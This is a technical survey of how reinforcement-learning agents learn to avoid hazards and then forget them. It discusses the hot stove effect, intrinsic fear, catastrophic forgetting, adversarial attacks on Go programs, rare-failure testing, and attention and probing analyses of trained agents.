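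The starting positions were symmetrical, but the agents learned different roles. The agent that found the reward first learned to go straight to its target, and the other learned to avoid the first agent. The second agent stepped aside when the two started face to face, and waited for the first to pass when their paths crossed at right angles.

Reddi and Vinnicombe explain this with three returns. Going straight without a collision gives the highest return (r_s), avoiding the other agent gives a slightly lower one (r_a), and colliding gives a very low one (r_d).

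| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| A goes straight | A: r_d, B: r_d | A: r_s, B: r_a |
| A avoids | A: r_a, B: r_s | A: r_a, B: r_a |

If one agent goes straight and the other avoids, neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The same structure appears in Hawks and Doves, a model of animal conflict in which an aggressive strategy competes with a yielding one.

A small head start can decide which agent takes which role. Suppose r_s is 1, r_a is 0.8 and r_d is −1. Going straight is then better than avoiding only if the other agent goes straight less than 10% of the time. Once the first agent to find the reward goes straight more often than that, the second does better by avoiding. This makes going straight safer for the first agent, which then has even less reason to give way.

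The first agent's collision rate is therefore low partly because the second agent avoids it. This lets the first agent pursue reward without learning to avoid the second. Collision rates alone would not show which agent was avoiding the other.

Reddi and Vinnicombe report that both agents first found a rough path to their targets and then refined it. An agent that starts at the edge must stay on the grid long enough to cross it, so it may well have learned to avoid the wrong edges before it ever reached the right one, even though the reported order looks like scoring before avoidance. Agents that cannot yet cross the grid may seldom meet, and collisions become a common danger only when both are good enough to reach the middle. An agent therefore cannot always learn about harm at the start. Reddi and Vinnicombe give no learning curves or counts of repeated runs, so the timing is uncertain,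 as is how reliably the first agent to find the reward takes the direct route.

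## What agents learn and forget about the states they avoid

An agent learns about a hazard by running into it, so it stops learning about the hazard once it starts avoiding it. This can lead to two opposite errors. If the agent keeps a separate value estimate for every state, as a table-based Q-learner does, the estimate for an avoided state stays where the last visit left it, even if bad luck made it too low. If a neural network produces the estimates, all states share its weights, so training on safe states can gradually raise the estimate for a state that the agent was right to avoid.

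### The hot stove effect

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, defines the hot stove effect as a bias towards negative beliefs that comes from the way learners choose what to try. Learners discover that they have overrated an option because they keep choosing it, but when they underrate an option they choose something else, so the mistake remains.

Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives +2 or −1 with equal probability. The risky option is better, with an average reward of 0.5. An agent tries the risky option once, then always picks the option with the higher average reward so far. Half of such agents get −1 on the first try and never choose the risky option again, because its recorded average stays at −1, below the safe option's 0.

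Others win at first and give up after a run of losses. Let q be the probability that an agent's running total ever drops a point below its current level. Either the next payoff takes it there at once, or the total rises by 2 and then has to drop by a point three times:

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}q^3$$

The relevant solution is 0.618, so about 62% of agents permanently abandon the better option. This assumes an agent with an average of exactly 0 keeps trying it. Forcing every agent to try the risky option ten times before choosing freely would reduce the share to about 24%.

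These agents weigh gains and losses equally, yet most end up behaving as if they disliked risk. An observer who sees an agent avoid a gamble therefore can't tell whether it has a risk-averse objective, such as CVaR, or was just unlucky early on.

The same thing can happen in the two-route game. Suppose the agent knows that the long route returns 0.569 and judges the short route by the average return of its own attempts. With no penalty, a fall in either of the first two attempts lowers that average below 0.569, so at least 19% of agents give up the short route, even though it is better. With a penalty of 1, the short route is still better, at 0.686, but a fall in any of the first five attempts lowers the average below 0.569, and at least 41% of agents give it up. The penalty makes the returns more variable, so a misleading early average is more likely.

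Random exploration can correct these errors, but slowly if the avoided place is several moves away. If an agent has four possible moves and picks one at random 10% of the time, it has a 2.5% chance of making any particular move it would not otherwise choose. If reaching the avoided place takes four such moves in a row, the agent succeeds about once in 2.6 million attempts.

### Sampling less instead of never

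Denrell shows that the bias against an option arises even when a bad impression only makes the learner sample it less often. In earlier theory, the learner avoided the option completely.

In his main example, a learner observes k payoffs from an option with a true average of 0. It then takes h more samples if the first average was positive and l more if it was not. The final average over all the samples has an expected value of

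$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. With two samples at first, then ten after a good start or one after a bad start, the expected final average is −0.141 when σ is 1. About 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

The bias is negative because the learner takes fewer samples after a bad start, so the early payoffs keep more weight in its average. If the first two payoffs average +1 and the next ten average 0, the overall average shrinks to about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and the learner takes only one more sample, with a payoff of 0, the average shrinks only to about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad ones leave a larger error. If the learner instead took more samples after a bad start, the bias would be positive.

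Denrell proves that the negative bias holds for any payoff distribution if the size of the second sample always increases with the average of the first. He proves the same for learners that give more weight to recent payoffs, as a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate does when choosing between options with immediate rewards.

Even among Bayesian learners, which combine their observations with accurate prior knowledge, most end up with a belief below the prior average when payoffs and prior are both normally distributed and a better impression leads to more sampling. The average belief across many such learners is still correct, because a minority with high beliefs balances out the rest.

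The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, so an agent that occasionally revisits a state it usually avoids will eventually correct its estimate. If the state is harmful, however, these visits cause further harm.

### Why people learned wins better than losses

Avoiding a bad option can also leave an agent with too high an estimate of its value. Hao, Cabrera-Haro and colleagues (2022), in *Why do valence asymmetries emerge in value learning?*, modelled an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between two images. In the win pair, one image won points 80% of the time and the other 20%. The images in the loss pair lost points at the same rates, and a third pair never changed the score. Each participant saw each pair 100 times.

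Of 287 participants, 191 chose correctly at least 65% of the time in the last block. This group learned to pick the better image more reliably in the win pair than in the loss pair, although the difference in average payoff between the two images was the same in both pairs. The gap narrowed with practice but persisted to the end.

Hao and colleagues reproduced this with a simple learner that treats gains and losses alike. It starts every value at 0, moves the chosen image's value towards each outcome, and usually picks the image with the higher value. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the learner used the settings that earned the most reward, a learning rate of 0.27 and a choice sharpness of 9.02.

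The first few choices show the cause. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the learner picks the better image in the win pair and wins. The better image now has a value of 0.27 and the other has a value of 0, so the learner will pick the better image again with a probability of 92%. Another win raises that probability to 98.5%.

In the loss pair, suppose the learner picks the worse image and loses. That image's value falls to −0.27 while the better image's value stays at 0, so the learner will again pick the better image 92% of the time. When it does and loses nothing, neither value changes, and the probability stays at 92%. If the better image then happens to cause a loss, the two values are equal and the learner is back to choosing at random.

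The learner's estimate of the worse image's value in the loss pair approaches the true average of −0.8 slowly, because the learner rarely picks that image. This estimate is too high, whereas in the hot stove effect the estimate is too low. In both cases the estimate stops changing because the learner avoids the option, and the error depends on the estimate's value at that point.

This effect is separate from how success rate changes the weight of wins and losses in a policy-gradient update. It can also occur without any special sensitivity to punishment, although Hao and colleagues do not rule that out in people. Their model could not explain the results of 8 of the 287 participants, who learned losses slightly better than wins. The model also does not account for the fact that people may have worked out one image's value from the other's results, which would let them learn about an image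 without choosing it.

### Removing an action after one bad outcome

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) presents an extreme form of avoidance learning called A-learning. The agent starts with a list of every action it may take for each feature it can observe. When an action leads to an aversive signal, the agent permanently removes that action for all the features present at the time. It also removes any action that leads to a state where no permitted actions are left, so removals spread backwards from dead ends. After each removal, the game restarts.

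Ameloot motivates A-learning with a choice between action a, which always gives a reward of +1, and action b, which repeatedly gives +5 for a long stretch and then −10 for an equally long stretch. In a simulation that alternated between the two actions, with stretches of 800 and a fixed learning rate of 0.25, the Q-value of b kept swinging between extremes. An A-learning agent treats −10 as an aversive signal and stops choosing b the first time it receives that reward.

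Because the agent only removes actions from a finite list, the list must eventually stop changing. Ameloot proves that if some policy never leads to an aversive signal, the agent will keep all of that policy's actions. If any actions remain for a starting state once the list is final, every later episode from that state avoids harm. The theorem doesn't specify how long the list takes to become final, and the agent generally can't detect when it has.

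A-learning rules out any action that ends badly once. In the two-route game, the agent would therefore drop the last move of the short route after its first fall, then the moves leading to it, and would keep the long route. If only the short route existed, the agent would end up with no permitted moves. Dead-end discovery would still allow that route, because it rules out only actions that are certain to end badly. If the −1 in the earlier gamble counted as aversive, every agent that kept playing, rather than 62% of them, would eventually abandon the risky option.

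A-learning guarantees that the agent never forgets a danger, because each warning has its own entry that later experience can't change. Neural networks don't store warnings in separate entries, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### How a neural network forgets a danger

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) describes agents that learn to avoid a catastrophe, forget about it, and have to suffer it again. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned from examples no longer in its training data.

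Suppose a deep Q-network keeps its last million steps in a replay buffer and learns from them in batches of 32. A beginner that dies every 200 steps has 5,000 deaths in the buffer, so one appears in about every sixth batch. An expert that dies every 100,000 steps has only ten, so one appears in about every 3,000th batch. After a million steps without a death, the buffer contains none. Keeping every step would delay the problem, but deaths would still make up a shrinking share of the data.

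The network keeps adjusting its weights to fit safe states, and nothing in the training data keeps its value estimates for dangerous states low. Increasing the penalty for a catastrophe doesn't solve this, because the network can forget a large penalty as well as a small one once the training data no longer includes examples of it.

Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to show the problem. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per step, with random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so the player does best by staying high on the hill, but going past either end is fatal. The game has a simple solution, which is to move right when below a certain point and left when above it.

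The deep Q-network quickly learned a good policy, but then kept returning to one that always moved right. Moving right brings more reward on the safe part of the hill, and a network trained mostly on those positions can predict that it also does so past the edge. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the network also kept causing catastrophes, eventually at a constant rate.

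### Intrinsic fear

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues propose a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The designer must be able to recognise a catastrophe when it happens, but need not know in advance which states lead to one.

Training works as follows:

1. After a catastrophe, the agent puts the states within the fear radius into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer.
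2. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety. The agent never discards danger states, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.
3. The Q-network learns from its ordinary replay buffer, but its target now includes a charge for fear:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here F(s′) is the fear model's output for the new state, and λ, the fear factor, scales the penalty. After a catastrophe that ends the game, the target is r − λ. In the experiments, λ started at 0 and rose gradually, which made training more stable.

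This method differs from an ordinary penalty because the fear model continues to train on a catastrophe, and to lower the Q-network's targets near the danger, even after the catastrophe has disappeared from the replay buffer.

Adding a charge changes what the agent maximises, so it may learn a worse policy. Lipton and colleagues limit this loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, and the fear model is accurate, then

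$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

where η is the average reward per step, π* is the best policy in the original game and π̃ is the best one with fear added. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With the λ of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, the bound for the same ε is 0.4, and above 2.5% it says nothing, because no loss can exceed 1. The bound is therefore of little use in games where good play means staying close to danger. It also concerns the best policy under the new rewards, and does not guarantee that a network will learn that policy or retain it.

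### What the fear charge does to a risky route

The fear radius and the fear factor both make the agent more cautious. In the two-route game, the agent prefers the long route only if the penalty for falling exceeds 2.37. With a fear radius of three steps and an exact fear model, each of the three states before the last move has a fear value of 0.1. The agent is then penalized for the same risk at several steps, so it takes the long route with any fear factor λ above about 0.55.

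But the fear model won't be exact, because half of its training examples come from the danger buffer no matter how rare danger is. Suppose the agent always takes the short route and records every state from its successful trips as safe. The three states then appear equally often in both halves of a batch, so the model learns a fear value of 0.5 for them, five times the true risk. Any λ above about 0.13 then makes the agent take the long route.

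After the agent switches to the long route, its fear value for the short route rises because the danger buffer still contains only short-route states, while the safe buffer fills with long-route states. When short-route states make up a tenth of the safe buffer, their fear value is about 0.91. An algorithm designed to stop agents from forgetting real dangers can therefore cause a hot stove effect.

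### Results with intrinsic fear

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs of the game. In Cart-Pole, with the same radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model signaled danger only during the last five moves, too late to keep the pole up. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 instead.

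Lipton and colleagues also showed the ordinary Q-network more of its past catastrophes during training, but this did not improve it, so missing data may not fully explain its failures. They conclude that the agent needs to learn about the danger zone as well as the catastrophe itself.

For the Atari games, they counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5:

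| Game | Reward, compared with the ordinary network | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher | About the same |
| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway | Learned to score, while the ordinary network earned nothing | Not the main difference |

These results are weaker evidence about forgetting than those from the toy games. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only by reaching the other side. The ordinary network never scored within the few thousand episodes allowed, so it had failed to learn the task rather than forgotten it. The fear model also gave the agent information about lost lives that the ordinary network's rewards did not contain. In Seaquest, the agent with the fear model earned more reward but was no safer, which Lipton and colleagues suggest may reflect an incentive to trade lives for points.

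### Forgetting in Pong

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem in an agent without a replay buffer. They trained it to play Pong with A3C, a policy-gradient method that learns from fresh experience, and made the bottom of the screen off limits. A separate program blocked each attempt to enter that zone, and the agent received a penalty for trying.

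The agent mastered the game but still attempted the forbidden move about once per 100,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues tested whether randomness in its choices or continued learning caused these attempts by removing each in turn. The table shows attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose its moves | Learning continued | Learning rate set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
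| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not reduce the rate of attempts while learning continued, and the attempts became less frequent only when the learning rate was 0. In the ordinary agent, the probability of making the forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten, even after the agent had mastered the game.

Saunders and colleagues take this as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting. It does show that continued learning caused most of the lapses, but a frozen agent keeps whatever policy it had when training stopped, so an agent frozen during a lapse would have kept making the mistake. Freezing also stops the agent from learning anything else, so it suits a finished agent better than one still improving.

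These experiments are eight or nine years old and used small networks, so their failure rates may not apply to current agents. But whatever the size of its network, an agent that learns mainly from its own recent play will have less data about a danger as it gets better at avoiding it.

### Finding an expert's failures from a beginner's

Rare failures are hard for agents to remember and for researchers to study because both see so few of them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on another 300,000 random episodes would still have a 6.5% chance of finding no failures.

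Their method uses the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. During training, they record each episode's starting conditions, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. A network then learns to predict failure from these records. To find a failure in the finished agent, the method draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

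The predictor only has to rank situations correctly by risk, without estimating how often the expert fails. If an awkward starting pose is ten times as dangerous as a normal one for both the beginner and the expert, the beginner's many falls reveal this ratio long before the expert's few falls could.

Uesato and colleagues also tested a driving agent. The starting condition was the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The table shows the number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median of five agents in each task.

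| Task | Random testing | Guided by earlier failures | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

A simpler method, which reran the exact situations in which the agent had failed during training, needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the typical humanoid agent. It found none in one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those situations without becoming safe in similar ones.

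Measuring how often failures happen is harder than finding one, because a search that favours dangerous situations exaggerates the risk. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving a failure less weight the more their method favoured the situation in which it occurred. If the method tested a pose 50 times as often as it would occur naturally, each fall from that pose counts as one fiftieth of a fall. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for driving.

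The guided method also helps a designer choose between agents that all look safe. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The guided method picked an agent that was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

All of this assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to how experts fail. An expert that has found a fast route no beginner could reach may fail there in ways that no earlier record contains. For failures that do carry over, the records from early training are the most informative data available about an expert's remaining weaknesses, but an ordinary replay buffer discards them first.

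### Superhuman Go programs that lose to unusual play

Even expert Go programs can badly misjudge positions that their own play rarely produces. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a trained opponent that reliably beats KataGo with a "cyclic attack". The opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, and KataGo wrongly treats the stones as safe until it is too late to prevent their capture. One of the paper's authors learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

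The attacking program is otherwise weak and loses to amateurs. As Uesato and colleagues recommend, it first learned to beat a version of KataGo that hardly searched ahead, then moved on to versions that searched more. The trained program won 97% of games against a 2022 network that examined 4,096 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In each case, they trained new attackers against the defended program:

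- **Studying known attacks.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. It learned to defend against the original attacker, but a new version of the attack won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even when that network examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The last attacker won 42% of games against the last defender, again at 65,536 positions per move.
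- **A different type of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer. The new program lost 78% of games to a cyclic attack at the same search depth.

The attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Human players find all the variants about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to defend against one variant often failed against the next.

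In each of the nine rounds, the new defender could still beat the attackers from all previous rounds if it searched at least 16 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the defender's training window, which was large enough to contain games from every earlier round. This fits the idea that a network keeps avoiding a danger as long as the relevant examples stay in its training data, although Lipton and colleagues had no success with a similar approach. It may have worked in Go because the defenders played 18% of their training games against the latest attacker, which gave them a steady supply of complete games in which the danger mattered.

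The attackers' training windows were too short to keep games from earlier rounds, but the attackers could still beat the defenders from those rounds. An agent can therefore keep a skill after losing the data it learned from, at least when what it learns next is similar.

KataGo's original weakness is probably a failure to learn rather than forgetting. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. They reach this explanation mainly by ruling out the type of network, and they leave open whether the fault lies with deep learning more generally. Their newest KataGo network dates from May 2024, so later versions may defend better.

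A success rate applies only to the opponents and situations that produced it. KataGo won almost every ordinary game but was vulnerable to a strategy that a person could learn and repeat. More games of the same kind would have raised its measured skill without revealing this weakness to its developers or training it to avoid the positions that the strategy exploited.

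## Observing what agents attend to during training

An agent's score rises the longer it survives, so a rising score curve does not show whether the agent is surviving longer or scoring faster. Suppose two agents play a game in which every episode ends in death. At an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent), both survive for 100 steps and score 5 points per episode. At a later checkpoint, both score 20.

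| Agent | Points per episode | Steps survived | Deaths per 1,000 steps | Points per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, early | 5 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| A, later | 20 | 400 | 2.5 | 50 |
| B, later | 20 | 100 | 10 | 200 |

Agent A has only learned to die less often, and agent B has only learned to score faster, yet their score curves could be identical throughout. When an agent has improved at both, logarithms divide the credit. If S is the average score, L the average survival time and r the reward per step, then

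$$\log\frac{S_2}{S_1} = \log\frac{L_2}{L_1} + \log\frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

An agent that doubles both its survival time and its scoring rate also goes from 5 points to 20, and each change accounts for half of the improvement.

### What to record at each checkpoint

Researchers can tell these agents apart by testing each checkpoint with learning switched off, on the same levels every time, and recording:

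- survival time, and how many episodes reached the time limit
- deaths per 1,000 steps, with a separate count for each cause
- reward per step alive, calculated as total reward divided by total steps
- behaviour in test levels where reward and danger conflict

Survival time alone can hide most of a skilled agent's progress. With a limit of 1,000 steps per episode, an agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at each step survives for 952 steps on average. If it becomes ten times safer, the average rises only to 995, while deaths per 1,000 steps fall from 0.1 to 0.01. At the lower rate, researchers need about a million test steps to observe ten deaths.

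Tracking each cause of death separately matters because learning to avoid one hazard can expose the agent to another. For example, an agent that learns to jump over pits gets further into the level, where it may start running into enemies, so its total death rate can stay the same.

For the conflict tests, a designer could place the agent at the fork of the two-route game and count how often it takes the short route, then repeat the test with solid floor in place of the pit. If the agent takes the short route 95% of the time without the pit and 60% with it, the 35-point difference measures how strongly it avoids the pit. The designer could then add visible coins beyond the pit to see how much reward overcomes that avoidance.

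Such levels must also separate the reward from its usual surroundings. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that just runs to the right can score as well as one that pursues the coin. A test level with the coin somewhere else would distinguish the two agents.

### An average over wins alone

The average score can be wrong early in training. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying et al., 2026) describes a framework in which a language model writes JavaScript games for agents to train on. Three of the games, maze, heist and freeway, have no failure state, so an episode ends only when the agent wins or after 2,000 frames. Training with the IMPALA algorithm ran 6,144 copies of a game in parallel, so no copy could reach the limit until together they had played about 12.3 million frames. Every episode that finished before then was a win, so the early learning curves average only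 wins.

Suppose 3% of the copies have won 10 points before the first timeouts and the rest have scored nothing. The curve shows an average of 10, although the true average is 0.3. When the timeouts arrive, the curve drops sharply, and a reader could mistake the drop for forgetting. The finished IMPALA agents averaged only 1.7 on new maze levels, compared with 3.8 for random play.

In games where most episodes end in death, the same mistake makes survival look worse than it is, because the copies that die quickly finish first. Researchers can avoid both errors by fixing the number of test episodes in advance and waiting for all of them to finish. PlayTrain's games report wins, losses and timeouts separately, so deaths are easy to count directly.

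### Following attention through training

Checkpoint measures describe what an agent does, but not which objects on the screen influence it. The Doom heatmaps recorded only where agents went, and the Bossfight weights came from fully trained agents with a single-layer network. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tracked what agents with deeper networks attended to throughout training in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

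Their method starts from saliency maps, which give each pixel a number for its influence on a network's output. The paper calls an object's share of this influence "attention", a measurement that has nothing to do with the attention layers in language models. For the Atari games, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect 50 images in which all the chosen objects appear without overlapping, and label the pixels of each object.
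2. Trace the network's output back to its last hidden layer, and keep the units that account for 90% of it.
3. Trace each of these units back to the pixels, and add up the results for each object.
4. Average over the images, and repeat with the same images at later checkpoints.

The attention on an object o is then

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k} R_k(x)\sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where N is the number of images, R_k(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output for image x, and the last sum is the relevance of the object's pixels to that unit. If two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball accounts for 50% of the first and 10% of the second, the ball's attention in that image is 0.33. Because the images stay the same, any change in attention must come from a change in the network.

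Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. PPO and the similar A2C are policy-gradient methods, while DQN and QR-DQN use a replay buffer. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that estimates the distribution of returns. The last column shows how clearly the trained agents' attention differed between algorithms, from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation.

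| Game | Labelled objects | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Ball, paddle, bricks, score | 0.90 |
| Pong | Ball, both paddles, both scores | 0.80 |
| Space Invaders | Agent, hiding spots, shots, aliens, score | 0.88 |
| Ms. Pacman | Agent, ghosts, lives, fruits, score | 0.93 |

In all four games, most of the change in attention came early in training and was broadly similar under every algorithm. In Breakout, where the agent bounces a ball to knock out bricks, attention shifted from the bricks and score display towards the ball and paddle before the score noticeably improved. One difference between algorithms was that A2C agents attended more to the opponent's score early in Pong training.

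The algorithms diverged later. In Breakout, attention to the bricks rose again to about 60% under DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% under A2C and PPO. DQN's attention to the bricks had also risen early, as its score levelled off near 200. The other three algorithms went on to score about 400.

These differences predicted which agents would fail when the game's appearance changed. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

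The replay buffer explains part of the difference. Attention to the bricks rose from roughly 25% to 60% as the buffer grew, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with the new colours. Beylier and colleagues suggest that a buffer gives rare but informative events more influence because the learner can reuse them many times. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and the researchers trained only three agents per buffer size.

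### Two balls in Pong

Researchers can't easily change the rewards in Atari games, so Beylier and colleagues built their own version of Pong. In the ordinary game, the agent gained 1 point for getting the ball past its opponent and lost 1 for missing it. A second version added another ball that had no effect on the reward. In a third, the agent gained 1 point each time it hit the second ball and lost 1 each time it missed.

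In all three versions, agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the moving balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to their own paddle. The last shift came late and coincided with better play.

By the end of training, agents attended mainly to the first ball when only that ball carried a reward, and mainly to the second when both did. This is probably because hitting the second ball earned a reward immediately, whereas hitting the first earned one only if the opponent missed it. Across 50 agents per version, attention almost completely separated the two versions with a second ball, scoring 0.97 on the scale used in the table.

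To check whether attention matched behaviour, Beylier and colleagues gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. Agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. Agents trained with the worthless second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes played it.

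This sequence does not show whether the agents learned avoidance or pursuit first. Missing the ball loses a point and returning it can win one, so attention to the ball is consistent with either.

### Whether the data separate threats from rewards

The attention score has no sign, which limits what it can show even in Ms. Pacman, which looks like a better test because its labels distinguish ghosts from fruits. The method used for the Atari games keeps only positive contributions, and the three alternatives that Beylier and colleagues tried all discard the sign. If a ghost lowers one agent's value estimate by 0.3 and raises another's by 0.3, a map based on the size of the effect treats both agents alike, although one may be avoiding the ghost and the other chasing it.

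The labels also don't match threats and rewards neatly. In Ms. Pacman, a frightened ghost is a target instead of a danger, and the dots that supply much of the score have no label. In Space Invaders, an alien is both a danger and a source of points. Beylier and colleagues plot separate curves for ghosts and fruits but do not discuss which curve rose first. Even if they did, the order would not show which object the agent had learned to avoid.

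Comparing attention across different objects is risky. In the custom Pong game, doubling the size of the ball increased attention to it even in an untrained network. Tracking how attention to one object changes over time is therefore more informative than comparing attention to a ghost with attention to a fruit.

Saliency therefore shows what a network is sensitive to, but not what the agent does with that information. Users tend to assume that a score of zero means the model ignores a pixel, but Kim (2023) explained in a Stanford lecture that attribution tools can provably fail to match what users expect. Beylier and colleagues added the colour changes and the two-ball trials because earlier work, which they cite, found that researchers had tested only 7% of interpretations of saliency by experiment.

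### What AlphaZero's network contains at each stage

Probing checks whether an agent's network contains a specific piece of information. A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact about the game, such as whether a queen is under attack, from the network's activity. If the probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the information is present in a form the probe can decode.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network estimates the expected result and the probability of each move, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. The probes were linear, and a penalty on their weights restricted them to a small part of the network's activity. For concepts with a numerical value, such as the balance of material, the measure of success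 was

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where c_m is the true value in position m, ĉ_m is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for many concepts, at every layer, across a million training steps. Many concepts began to be readable at around 32,000 steps, and AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed rapidly in the same period. The overall evaluation produced by Stockfish, a conventional chess program, was hard to read from the network before 16,000 steps, and the accuracy of reading it levelled off at about 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

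Ten evenly spaced checkpoints would have missed most of this change, because the first would have come at 100,000 steps. Attention in the Atari games also changed mostly early in training, so researchers who want to know what an agent learns first need closely spaced checkpoints near the start.

Material, threats and king safety followed different courses:

- **Material.** Each player's piece count was readable from the start, because it is visible in the input. The difference between the two players' material became readable only with training.
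- **Threats.** The trained network contained information about checks, queen captures and whether the opponent could checkmate on the next move. The last of these became easier to read from layer to layer. The overall threat score was most readable in the early layers and much less so later, so the network may use it for an intermediate calculation and then discard it or store it in a more complicated form.
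- **King safety.** This finding comes from a separate analysis that used chess concepts to predict AlphaZero's own value estimate. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material. King safety and the mobility of the pieces became important only relatively late. The result therefore concerns how much king safety counted, and the network may have contained the information earlier.

Attention to material covers harm as well as gain, because losing a queen changes the material difference as much as capturing one. These results therefore do not show that an agent learns to gain material before it learns to stay safe. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its overall success rate did not rise as it improved. The results show an order of learning in chess, but not how an agent's attention changes as it goes from losing most of its games to winning them.

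A probe can also find information that the agent never uses. The position of a pit in a gridworld is part of the input, so a probe might read it from the network before the agent has learned anything. McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) dealt with part of this problem in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* by combining probes with tests of play. They studied an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. At 21 checkpoints, they tested whether the network encoded standard patterns, such as the "bridge", which lets a player join two pieces whatever the opponent does. Because a probe can learn arbitrary patterns, they subtracted its accuracy on boards with scrambled cells from its accuracy on unscrambled boards.

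They then set up positions in which the agent would win only if it used the pattern correctly. The agent began to improve on these tests about halfway through training, and by the end it could use every connecting pattern to win. The agent passed the tests using search before its network could pass them alone. For the bridge, the correct move started to stand out from the alternatives some time before the agent could reliably play it.

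Lovering and colleagues also defined patterns for moves a player should avoid, such as filling a "dead" cell that cannot affect the result. A wasted move is only mildly harmful, but the same combination of probes and tests could work for pits or enemies. However, they did not check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a given board caused the agent to misplay it there, so the same approach would leave that question open for pits and enemies too.

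Later work on AlphaZero looked for concepts that people had not already named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used the program's training history to select complex chess positions, extracted concepts from them, and checked that another AI agent could learn each one. Four leading grandmasters also studied the concepts. Teaching a concept successfully shows that it carries useful information, but does not directly test whether AlphaZero relies on it.

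### Making an agent blind to hazards

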